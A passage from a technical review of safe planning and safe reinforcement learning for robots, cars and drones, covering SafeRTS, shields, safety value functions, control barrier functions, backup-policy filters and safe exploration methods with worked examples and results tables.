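For the test, the team divided the road into half-metre steps. The car could accelerate, brake or hold its speed, up to 15 metres per second. Its starting speed ranged from 0 to 5 metres per second, and the team tried four sets of limits for comfortable driving. SafeTLP took much less time than plan-to-stop and found faster routes on average. The team describes no other traffic on the road, so the test gives little evidence of how often the fast route would be useless on a busy street.

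In that case, SafeTLP does extra work, but Cserna and colleagues prove that it expands at most twice as many states as plan-to-stop. The proof attempts expand each state at most once, because the planner records the states it has already tried, and the final exhaustive search expands each state once more. This count seems to omit the initial search for the fast route, which should raise the limit to three times as many. That is still a modest amount of extra work compared with what SafeTLP usually saves.

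A safety filter called gatekeeper, described in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), uses a similar procedure. It looks for the latest moment at which the machine can leave its planned route and still switch safely to a backup policy. If it finds no such moment, the machine continues on the last trajectory that passed the test, according to *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025).

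### Obstacles that move or hide

Moving obstacles complicate the learning step as well as the safety proofs. A delivery robot that finds a pedestrian crossing closed could record that it is closed at that exact moment, which is useless a second later, or that it is always closed, in which case the robot would never try it again. Thomas, Ruml and Shimony give an example in which a direct road to the goal takes one minute but is closed for the first 80 minutes, while a detour takes 11 minutes. An LSS-LRTA* agent that can expand one state per step learns that the goal is one minute away, because that will be true once the road opens. It then shuttles between the start and the beginning of the detour until the road opens.

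Their solution is to learn the remaining time as a function of the departure time. They tested a planner that did this for its current state and learned ordinary estimates for the other states. On a map from a computer game, it performed significantly better when it had few expansions per step, but the methods performed about equally well with very many expansions. None of these planners searches for a safety proof, and they all assume that the agent knows every obstacle's future path. Nobody seems to have combined time-dependent learning with SafeRTS.

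If the future is known, the planner can also compute plans before the agent needs to move. Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, compute the best plan for every possible starting time. Suppose a robot can take a 10-minute road that a train blocks from 3:20 to 3:40, or a 20-minute road that is always open. If the robot is ready to leave before 3:20, it should take the short road. Between 3:20 and 3:30 it should take the long one, and after 3:30 it should wait for the train to pass. The complete set of plans grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, and the robot can look up the right plan as soon as it knows when it will leave. On difficult problems, agents that replanned instead often failed.

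A car in a city has much less information. In February 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi in San Francisco hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites this accident and two similar ones as the motivation for its planner. The planner tracks everywhere a hidden vehicle could be, assuming that vehicle obeys speed limits and other traffic rules. It makes a hopeful plan, which assumes that no hidden vehicle emerges, and a fallback plan, which avoids a collision wherever a hidden vehicle may be. The car follows the hopeful plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback from the previous round of planning.

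The principle is the same as in SafeRTS, but the proof must now hold for every world in a set of possible worlds. The guarantee assumes that hidden road users obey the rules and that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight. The planner controls only the car's speed, so the car cannot swerve.

### Looking up the answer

All the planners that build safety proofs do so while the agent is moving. For a small machine in a familiar place, a computer can instead work out beforehand which states are unsafe, and the planner can look them up. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026) did this in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* for a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. The state consisted of the robot's position, speed and heading.

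The planner uses three precomputed tables. The first gives the shortest time in which the robot could reach a goal if there were no obstacles, and serves as the heuristic h. The second lists the states from which the robot cannot avoid hitting walls or furniture. The third lists the states from which it cannot avoid a collision with a moving person, assuming that the person is trying to run into the robot. During the search, the planner adds a state to the frontier only if neither the second nor the third table lists it.

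The time table is useful because the distance heuristic doesn't account for which way the robot is facing. In one example, the heuristic gives 4.2 seconds whether the robot faces toward the goal or away from it, while the table gives 5.8 seconds in one case and 7.9 in the other. On four test routes, A* with the distance heuristic expanded 12.9 million nodes and took 414 seconds. With the table, it expanded about 650,000 nodes, took 21 seconds, and found equally good routes.

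Discarding unsafe states saved less work. It reduced A*'s expansions by 15%, but the planner took 11% longer overall because it had to consult a large table for each state. Its main benefit was reliability. On 100 random routes, Hu and colleagues compared the options using a faster variant of A* with a time limit of 0.04 seconds:

| Heuristic | States discarded | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| distance | those inside an obstacle | 81 |
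| distance | unsafe ones | 85 |
| time table | those inside an obstacle | 83 |
| time table | unsafe ones | 97 |

In a crowded real room, the planner completed all six trips when it used both tables and one when it used only the unsafe-state table. With only the time table, it completed none because the robot drove too close to obstacles and got stuck.

Simulated people were harder to avoid. When one walked straight at the robot, discarding only the states listed as unsafe led to failure in all five trials. Hu and colleagues explain that the robot reacted too late. An exact table should prevent this, since a robot outside the unsafe set can by definition still escape. But the table covers only a fixed period ahead, so a state missing from it may still lead to a collision later. The monitor that checked one step ahead for the car had the same weakness.

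The team's remedy was to discard states in which safety was deteriorating too quickly. If V is the worst separation that the table predicts from the current state, the planner rejects a next state with value V′ when

V′ < (1 − αΔt)V,

where Δt is the time step and α sets how strict the rule is. With their settings, the robot could lose at most 40% to 60% of its remaining margin in half a second. It then passed the person safely in all five trials, starting its detour about 3.5 metres away.

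The extra caution slows the robot. With two people walking around a real room, it took 264 seconds to complete its patrols under the stricter rule and 171 seconds when it discarded only unsafe states, with no collisions in either case. A planner that treated people as stationary obstacles took 135 seconds and had three collisions.

These tables replace most of the work SafeRTS does during the search, but only for the situation they describe. The table for the room took 26 minutes to compute and fills 1.2 gigabytes, and it becomes unreliable if someone moves a cupboard. A larger building or a robot with more joints would require far more time and storage. SafeRTS needs only a rule that recognises some safe states and a rough estimate of how far away they are, so it is more practical when the map is new or the machine has too many states to tabulate.

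## Overriding an unsafe action as it is chosen

Planners such as SafeRTS choose routes, so they can commit only to those proven safe. A reinforcement learning policy usually gives only the next action, so there is no route to check. The designer can instead place a shield, also called a safety filter, between the policy and the machine. The shield lets a proposed action pass if the system can provably avoid failure from every state the action may lead to. Otherwise, it substitutes an action from the backup policy.

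Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, write this rule in one line. If R is a set of states in which the backup policy can avoid failure, and b(s) is the backup action, then

executed action = a if T(s, a) ⊆ R, and b(s) otherwise.

The rule works if R is an invariant set and b(s) never leads out of it. A system that starts in R then stays there, because both the backup action and any action that passes the check keep it in R. This holds for any policy, even a partly trained or bad one.

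For example, when the car on the line is moving at speed 4 with the wall in the 13th cell ahead, and its policy proposes to speed up, the shield brakes instead, because speeding up would take the car to a state outside R. Nearly all the difficulty is in finding R, since the rule itself is simple.

### Shields computed from a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a list of safety rules and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. A program turns the rules and model into a game in which the environment makes the worst move the model allows and the system replies with an action. R is the set of states from which the system can follow the rules forever. If the game is finite, the program can compute R with a worst-case method like the min-max backup.

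Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to one litre per second flows out, and one to two litres per second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The tank must not overflow or run dry. The learner must save energy, and the designer does not know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

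The game for this tank has 602 states. Its solution forbids the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The tank is not yet full at 94 litres, but three seconds of inflow could add six litres and fill it. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because if the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could run dry before the valve could open again. The heater is not part of the game, which keeps the game small.

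A shield can also be "preemptive", giving the learner a list of allowed actions before the policy chooses. A "post-posed" shield checks the action after the policy chooses it, so it works even with a finished policy that cannot receive such a list. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield forbids an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model, whatever the learner does next.

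The post-posed shield replaces a forbidden action with an arbitrary safe one, which can be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner rank several actions, so that the shield can take the first safe one. Jin and colleagues instead look at what each safe action would lead to. Their method starts from a table, learned in training, that estimates the reward to come from each action in each state. It then proceeds as follows:

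1. Check whether the learned policy stays safe for the next N steps. If so, follow it.
2. Otherwise, copy the part of the table that covers nearby states.
3. Simulate moves from those states with the shield switched on, and update the copy with the resulting rewards.
4. Take the best action according to the copy, after the shield has checked it once more.

Jin and colleagues tested this on grids of at most 7 by 7 cells that had changed since training. In one test, new obstacles blocked the learned route. A shield that replaced each unsafe action with "stop" left the agent standing in front of them forever. Under the new method, the agent walked in circles with N = 0 but found the new shortest route with N = 1. With that setting, its paths from several starting cells were about 6% longer than the best ones, because it sometimes chose a safe action at random to escape from loops.

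In the other test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. The plain "stop" shield did best here because it made the agent wait at the gate and then go through. This was partly luck, since the agent would also have waited if the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, even though going around would then have been quicker.

Looking further ahead takes more time. In the test with new obstacles, each step took 1.15 seconds with N = 1 and 1.76 seconds with N = 2. The method finds the best safe route only if its model is complete, nothing moves, and N is large enough to cover every reachable state. Moving obstacles also make the shield very restrictive. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of either grid.

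### The worst margin ahead

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so a program cannot list all its states. For such systems, engineers use the safety value function, the worst margin ahead under the safest behaviour. With g(s) for the current margin, which is negative exactly in the failure states, its formula is

V(s) = max over policies of min over times t of g(s_t).

When every action has one outcome s′, this function satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow:

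V(s) = min { g(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

The worst margin is the smaller of the present margin and the worst future margin. An ordinary Bellman equation adds up rewards, but taking the minimum suits safety better because a wide margin later cannot make up for a crash now.

For the car, let g be the number of free cells in front of it, counted as negative if braking would carry it past the start of the wall. The car never reverses, so its worst margin is the one it has left when it stops. If the wall is in the nth cell ahead and the speed is v, then

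V = n − 1 − v(v − 1)/2.

At speed 4 with the wall in the 13th cell, the driver has these choices:

| Action | New speed | Free cells afterwards | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed up | 5 | 7 | −3 |
| hold | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| brake | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The current state therefore has the value min{12, 6} = 6. A shield allows an action if V stays at zero or above, so it permits holding and braking but not speeding up.

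The sign of V is a safety predicate, and if V is exact, the sign identifies every state from which failure is avoidable. The sign does not indicate whether a goal is still reachable. The size of V is a margin in cells, not a distance to safety. At speed 5, the car needs five steps to stop whether the wall is in the 11th cell, where V = 0, or in the 31st, where V = 20.

### A discount that makes the value learnable

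The equation for V, like the update rule for finite models, can have more than one solution. For a car that cannot move and has five free cells in front of it, the equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which is true for V = 5 but also for V = −100. A learner that starts from a bad guess may never correct it.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, credit Fisac and others with the standard remedy, published in 2019. It adds a discount factor γ below 1:

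V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }.

For the broken-down car, the only solution is now V = 5. With γ = 0.9, an estimate of −100 becomes −89.5 after one update, so the error shrinks from 105 to 94.5. Every update multiplies the largest error by at most 0.9, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can estimate V from experience.

Discounting biases the value towards optimism, because each step mixes in some of the present margin, which is never smaller than the worst one. The car at speed 5 with the wall in the 8th cell is certain to crash, and its true value is −3. The discounted equation gives −2.8 with γ = 0.99 and −1.1 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.8 it gives +0.4, which wrongly classifies the car as safe. The sign becomes reliable only as γ approaches 1, where learning is slowest.

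*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) instead defines the safety value as the probability that the system never fails. The discounted version is the probability of getting through an episode without failure when the episode ends at random after each step with probability 1 − γ. It has the same bias, since the doomed car is certain to hit the wall after three steps, but its discounted probability of staying safe is 1 − γ³, or 27% with γ = 0.9 and 3% with γ = 0.99.

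Discounting leaves only one solution, but V is still hard to compute for systems with many dimensions. The classical method stores V on a grid of states. With 100 points along each dimension, a three-dimensional system needs a million values, a six-dimensional one needs 10^12, and a ten-dimensional one needs 10^20, which would fill 100 million terabytes at one byte each. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* puts the practical limit at six continuous dimensions. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needs about ten for its position, velocity and orientation.

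### Slowing down before the boundary

A shield that checks only the sign of V doesn't intervene until the last moment. If the policy keeps heading for the edge of the safe set, the shield repeatedly overrides it, and Rao and colleagues describe the resulting interventions as erratic and jittery. A control barrier function h avoids this by limiting how fast the safety margin may shrink. Like V, h is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it.

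Suppose the system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, where x is the state and u is the action. Engineers call such a system control-affine because the action enters only as a multiplier of B(x). The filter accepts an action if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes under the action. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. If an action breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest one that satisfies it.

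Cruise control was an early application. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) cites a paper on it from 2014. For a car that approaches a fixed wall at speed v, has a distance d left and can brake at a, a suitable function is h = d − v²/2a, the distance left over after an emergency stop. Take α(h) = h, with time in seconds. The inequality then becomes

u ≤ a(h/v − 1).

At 10 metres per second with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it gives these limits:

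| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

A filter that switches only at the boundary would allow full acceleration until h reached zero and then brake as hard as it could. The barrier rule corrects gently at first and brakes that hard only if the car has used up its margin. Hu and colleagues used a version of this inequality for discrete time steps to keep their robot away from walking people.

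A valid h is hard to find, even though the inequality is easy to check. For the car, h = d − v²/2a works because full braking keeps it constant, so at least one available action always satisfies the inequality. The simpler choice h = d fails because its rate of change, −v, does not contain the acceleration. The inequality becomes d − v ≥ 0, which the driver's action at that instant cannot affect. For a quadrotor with limited thrust, nobody has a comparably simple formula for a valid h. An exact safety value function could serve as h, but computing one requires the grid again.

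### Rolling a backup policy forward

A designer can avoid computing the whole safe set by starting from a small part of it. Near a resting state, such as a quadrotor hovering or a car in the middle of its lane, linear feedback is usually enough to keep the system steady. The states where engineers can prove this form a certified base set. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed time T. If the simulated system reaches the base set without failing on the way, the state is safe.

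The states that pass this test form the backup-induced invariant set. A system in the set can stay in it by following the backup policy to the base set and then using the certified controller. Formally, let Φ(x, t) be the state that the backup policy reaches from x after time t. Let h_S be the margin to failure and h_B the margin inside the base set. The barrier function is then

h(x) = min { min over t from 0 to T of h_S(Φ(x, t)), h_B(Φ(x, T)) }.

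This is close to the definition of V, but it follows one fixed policy for a limited time instead of the best policy forever. It is also a safety proof in the sense used by SafeRTS, with a fixed rule in place of a search. The filter simulates only one path from the current state, so it does not have to fill a grid.

The size of the set depends on the backup policy. If the car's backup policy brakes at every step, it can stop from speed 5 within 10 cells. If it brakes only at every second step, starting with a step at constant speed, it needs 5 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 25 cells. The filter would then reject the state at speed 5 with the wall in the 11th cell, although braking at every step would stop the car in time. A poor backup policy therefore makes the filter overcautious, but cannot make the filter accept an unsafe state, because the car would crash in the simulation.

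*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compared a filter of this kind with one that consulted a learned safety value function. Both used a learned backup policy for a simulated two-wheeled car with more than 40 sensor readings. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The learned value function was sometimes wrong, so the filter that used it allowed some collisions, though fewer than two learners without a filter had. The filter that simulated the backup policy until the car stopped allowed no collisions in either task, over five training runs each.

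### Learning a better backup policy

PS2-RL, the method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trains the backup policy in two phases to make the safe set as large as possible. In the first phase, a learner receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the base set and nothing if it fails first. With a discount factor β, a safe arrival after N steps gives a return of β^N, so maximizing the return favors safe routes and, among those, faster ones. The smallest attainable N is the true distance to safety that d_safe estimates.

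In the second phase, the backup policy is fixed and a new policy learns the actual task. Its last layer replaces each proposed action with the closest one that satisfies the barrier inequality at every point on the simulated backup path. The backup action always satisfies this inequality, so there is always at least one permitted action.

The main theorem states that every policy with this layer, trained or not, keeps the system safe as long as the system starts in the backup-induced set. The learned part of the backup policy needs no separate safety proof because the simulation checks it each time. A second theorem shows that the layer does not limit which of the permitted policies the network can express. PS2-RL can only find policies whose safety can be verified using its backup policy, so the best one it can find may be worse than the best safe policy overall.

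These guarantees apply to deterministic, control-affine systems whose equations the designer knows. The controller also has to act often enough that each check keeps the system safe until the next one.

In the first test, a simulated unicycle, a simplified vehicle that steers and changes speed, had to follow a wavy line that swung 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre. It also had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre, so following the line exactly would have been unsafe. In the second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres while staying below a ceiling at 3 metres. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each run.

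| Method | Unicycle: safe episodes | Unicycle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
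| heavy penalty, no filter | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| light penalty, no filter | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

Some sideways error was unavoidable. Even a vehicle that followed the line perfectly where it could, and drove along the limit everywhere else, would have had an error of about 0.35 metres over a full wave, so 0.53 metres is a good result. The light-penalty learner matched it only by leaving the lane in nearly every episode. Model predictive shielding also simulates a backup policy but simply switches to it when necessary.

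The learned backup policy accounts for most of the improvement over the hand-designed one. From quadrotor states relevant to the task, the learned policy reached the base set in 84% of cases, compared with 60% for the hand-designed policy. Near the ceiling, the rates were 69% and 36%. A separate unicycle test with a longer simulation time compared the learned set with the largest possible set, which can still be computed on a grid in three dimensions. At a speed of 5 metres per second, the learned set covered 98% of the largest possible set.

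The heavy-penalty learner is underrated. On the quadrotor it had a smaller error than three of the four filtered methods, and it never rose more than 4 millimetres above the limit. A designer who can tolerate an overshoot that small may not need a filter. PS2-RL adds a proof, and it also performed better in these two tests.

The filter takes little time to run. The quadrotor's controller needed 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, and 0.82 with two side walls added. Training took about 13 hours. Training and testing were both in simulation, where the filter's equations are exactly right.

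### When the model is wrong or too cautious

A filter's safety proof assumes an exact model of the machine, and no real machine matches its model exactly. If worn brakes take two steps to lower a car's speed by one, the car may need 25 cells to stop from speed 5. A filter that still uses a stopping distance of 10 cells will permit a crash, even though its proof remains valid for a car with good brakes.

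This dependence is explicit in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve. If the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield is no longer required to keep the system safe. Suppose the water tank springs a leak that doubles its outflow. The shield lets the valve close at 4 litres, but the tank can lose 6 litres before the valve opens again, so it can run dry. Observing behaviour that the model rules out proves that the model is wrong, so the designer could at least use it as an alarm.

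Engineers can also build some error into the model. They add a disturbance d, such as wind or a slippery road, and assume that it always does the most harm:

V(s) = min { g(s), max over a of min over d of V(s′) }.

The order matters because the disturbance can depend on the chosen action. Suppose the car may slide one cell further than intended on every move. It then needs 14 cells to stop from speed 5, instead of 10. If the car is at speed 4 and the wall is in the 13th cell, holding that speed could take five cells and stopping afterwards another nine, two more than the 12 available. The shield now forbids holding speed as well as speeding up, so the car has to brake.

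Assuming a larger disturbance protects against more errors but permits fewer actions, until the car can hardly move. Li and colleagues offer a less rigid approach for systems that can learn about their surroundings while operating, which treats the system's current belief as part of the state. A car that assigns 90% probability to a dry road has a different safety value from one that assigns 50%, even at the same speed and place. An action that reveals the road's grip early, such as a light touch on the brakes, can therefore raise the value. The approach gives a probability of staying safe, so the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

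### Learners that lean on the filter

A policy trained with a safety filter may never learn to be safe without it. Removing the filter layer from PS2-RL's trained quadrotor policy reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to zero. Alshiekh and colleagues anticipated this problem. If the learner credits its unsafe proposal with the reward earned by the replacement action, the proposal looks like a good action. They also considered a fixed punishment for unsafe proposals, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid all of them. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

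This is harmless as long as the filter works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that it need not reduce performance. The theorem assumes a "perfect" filter, which steps in only when an action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. If a learner finds the best policy for the filtered environment, and the same filter stays on afterwards, the policy and filter together perform as well as the best policy that is always safe. A designer can therefore compute the filter once and reuse it for any number of tasks, provided the machine and the definition of failure stay the same.

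The theorem does not cover how long learning takes, and real filters are rarely perfect. In the experiments with the two-wheeled car, filtered learners ended up with at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. On the circle, the filter that simulated the backup policy also sped up learning, probably because an unfiltered learner wasted many attempts hitting the wall.

A filter that picks the closest safe action can also slow learning. Suppose the highest permitted acceleration is zero. Proposals of 1, 3 and 5 metres per second squared all become zero and earn the same reward, so a learner that proposes 5 has no reason to try 1 instead. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), and examine whether it does more damage when the learner treats the filter as part of its environment or as part of its policy.

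If the filter belongs to the environment, the learner has no information about it. The learner trains a critic to estimate the reward that will follow each proposal, and adjusts its policy in the direction that raises this estimate. An accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, so no direction raises the estimate. If the filter belongs to the policy, the learner evaluates only the executed action and calculates how that action depends on the proposal. Changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 leaves the executed action at zero, so the calculated effect is also zero.

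Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same whether the filter is in the policy or in the environment. The individual updates are also identical for a common family of algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution and estimate only the value of states. With deterministic policies, aliasing always blocks some updates when the filter is in the policy, but when the filter is in the environment, aliasing blocks them only if the critic is accurate. A learned critic usually has enough error to leave a nonzero gradient.

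The test results were consistent with this. With deterministic policies, the environment version did clearly better at balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. The policy version did slightly better on the fourth task, balancing a pendulum. Several training runs of the policy version never settled on a good solution.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

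penalty = w × (distance between the proposed and the executed action)².

A proposal of 5 is then penalised more than a proposal of 1, which pushes the learner towards the safe actions. The penalty also changes the goal, and a large w made the pendulum learner much worse in the environment version. When the best action lies at the edge of the permitted ones, as it often does when steering around obstacles, a learner that stays away from that edge loses reward.

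Markgraf and colleagues adapted this penalty to the policy version by training a second critic to predict future penalties, and also tried a simpler correction based only on the current step. With the better of the two on each task, the policy version matched or beat the environment version, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. It therefore makes sense to start with the environment version.

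PS2-RL builds the filter into the policy during training. A policy that received the filter only after training reportedly tracked the loop 41% to 45% worse. This is good evidence for training with the filter on, but it does not show whether the filter should be in the policy or the environment, because the comparison did not include a policy trained with the filter in its environment.

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, use no filter. Their learner flies a quadrotor by choosing from a fixed list of controllers instead of setting the thrust directly. The designers have certified each controller as stable, so there is no unsafe proposal to override. In simulation, every policy they evaluated kept the aircraft within its limits. However, the proof has a gap because it uses a separate invariant set for each controller, and switching between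 two controllers that are stable separately can be unstable. To close the gap, the designers would need a single set that every controller on the list preserves.

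## Exploring an unknown environment from known safe states

A safety filter needs a model of the machine, or at least a list of certified controllers. A robot in an unfamiliar place may have neither. It has to try actions to find out what they do, but it can't use what it learns from an action that leaves it stuck at the bottom of a crater. To explore safely, it needs some way to judge an action before trying it. It can base that judgement on an existing controller, measurements of nearby places, records of what others did, or help from a person.

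### Optimism about the untried

Many exploration algorithms deliberately overestimate the value of actions the agent knows little about. R-MAX, for example, treats every poorly known transition as if it brought the largest possible reward. This works well in an ergodic environment, because the agent either finds the reward or learns that there is none and moves on. If some transitions are irreversible, the same rule draws the agent to them until it tries them.

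In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026), a simulated robot learns the cost of crossing each part of a warehouse. Its moves sometimes slip sideways, and contact with a moving obstacle ends the run. One of the methods compared, optimistic value iteration, assumes that each action has the lowest cost consistent with the data. In an extreme case, from an early version of the study, this method steered the robot toward the failure state.

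Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, each step costs at least 1, and an obstacle is right next to the robot. Reaching the goal costs at least 20, but a collision costs only 1 because it ends the run, so a learner that minimises total cost will choose the collision. Arief and colleagues solved the problem by telling every method in advance that failure carries a penalty, which was 80 in their warehouse tests. They mention the incident in a single remark without figures, so it shows how optimism can cause failure but not how often it does.

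Their own learner, DORA, plans on a map that contains no route into the failure state. A version that used this map but ignored slips still had about 219 contacts in 800 runs. DORA also penalizes each move according to where a slip might take the robot, and it had about 13 contacts, roughly as many as the best possible policy would have had. However, DORA was given the map and the probability of a slip, and had to learn only the costs.

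### A safety function and a backup policy

Hans and colleagues designed their 2008 method for industrial plants, which often have a controller that is safe but inefficient. They assume that exploration starts in a safe state and that some policy can keep the system safe. The existing controller serves as the backup policy. For the simulated gas turbine, this controller raised the fuel when the fuel was at 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise.

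The second component is a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward the system would meet if it took a given action and then followed the backup policy. Since a reward below −1 counts as damage, the agent may try an action only if the estimate is at least −1. The equations of the turbine give these values for two attempts to raise the fuel:

| Fuel | Humming | Immediate reward | What follows under the backup policy | Acceptable? |
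|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.18 | reward never falls below 0.39 | yes |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.66 | reward falls below −1 on the fifth step | no |

The agent doesn't know the equations, and it can't try the second action to find out. It has to fit a curve to the results of milder actions and extrapolate.

The agent explores in levels to keep the extrapolation short. The starting state has level 0. A new state reached by exploring from level l gets level l + 1, while a new state first reached under the backup policy gets the current level. The agent tries every acceptable action at one level before moving to the next.

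If no safe controller exists, the agent can learn a backup policy from a teacher's recorded actions. Hans and colleagues did this using the equation for the safety value function, but with the reward in place of the margin.

Neither of their two experiments caused any damage, and both gathered enough data to learn a policy that matched the optimal average reward of 1.166. The experiment with a learned backup policy explored a smaller area. Its teacher had supplied only 324 transitions, so the backup policy was weaker and the agent rejected some acceptable actions. The safety function has no error bound, so a bad extrapolation could approve a damaging action. Hans and colleagues list the missing bound as unfinished work.

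### Keeping a probable way back

Moldovan and Abbeel object that such methods rely on the best estimate of the environment and ignore how uncertain that estimate is. Their agent instead keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in.

Suppose someone recalls the robot at a random moment T while it is exploring. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

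P(the return policy reaches the starting state from the state at time T) ≥ δ,

where the probability covers the random recall time, the chance outcomes of actions, and the uncertainty about the environment. In one of their examples, each square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time. If it steps east, its way back leads over a square it has not seen, and one of the five possible heights would block it. The step is therefore acceptable for δ = 0.8, but not for δ = 0.9.

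Two simpler definitions fail. The first judges safety by planning in the average of all possible environments. Suppose a door on the way back is equally likely to be permanently locked or permanently unlocked. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. The second definition requires only that each possible environment contain some way back. If one of two exits is fatal, a way back exists, but the robot doesn't know which exit to take.

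Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that a program can check quickly. This condition uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about each move. If a move either always works or never works, and p is the probability that it always works, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). The penalty is about twice as large as necessary, so in the example with the unseen square, the planner estimates the risk as 40% instead of 20%.

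The planner first finds the return policy with the best guaranteed chance of getting back. It then chooses, from the exploration policies that meet the condition, the one with the largest bonus for new information. The robot takes one step, updates its belief and plans again.

They tested the method on a model of Martian terrain, 2 kilometres by 1, where the simulated rover could descend much steeper slopes than it could climb. Each run lasted 15,000 steps, and the score is the reduction in uncertainty about the height map:

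| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned more than twice as much under even the strictest of these limits. A limit of 1 made exploration impossible. With the averaged model and no penalty, the rover did no better with a limit of 0.98 than with none.

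These limits are weaker than they look, because δ applies to each plan separately and the robot makes a new plan after every step. A robot that took a full 2% risk 50 times would have only about a 36% chance of getting through all of them. The planner also fixes the return policy in advance, so it doesn't account for anything the robot might learn on the way back. Li and colleagues' 2026 approach removes that restriction by treating the current belief as part of the state.

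### Growing a set of safe states

SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads but has to learn which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent starts in a set of states that it knows are safe and can travel between. It also knows that r changes by at most L per unit of distance, so it can infer how safe unvisited states might be.

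A new state s joins the safe set if it passes three tests:

1. Some state s′ in the set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where l(s′) is the lowest plausible value of r(s′) and d is the distance.
2. A single action leads to s from a state in the set.
3. A path leads from s back to the set, and every state on it passes the first test.

A grid of eight cells is enough to see all three at work. Suppose that h is 0, that L is 2 per cell, and that a rover can measure the value of its own cell exactly. The true values, which the rover does not know, are these:

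| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 | B: 3 | C: 3 | D: 1 |
| E: 2 | F: 2 | G: 1 | H: 2 |

A wall separates A from E. The rover can descend the ledge between B and F but not climb it. It can move both ways between all other neighbouring cells. It starts in A, and after each round it measures the cells that have just joined.

| Round | Cell | Lowest possible value | Can the rover reach it? | Is there a safe return? | Joins? |
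|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 3 − 2 = 1 | from A | to A | yes |
| 1 | E | 3 − 2 = 1 | no, because of the wall | no | no |
| 2 | C | 3 − 2 = 1 | from B | to B | yes |
| 2 | F | 3 − 2 = 1 | from B | no | no |
| 3 | D | 3 − 2 = 1 | from C | to C | yes |
| 3 | G | 3 − 2 = 1 | from C | to C | yes |
| 3 | F | 3 − 2 = 1 | from B | through G to C | yes |
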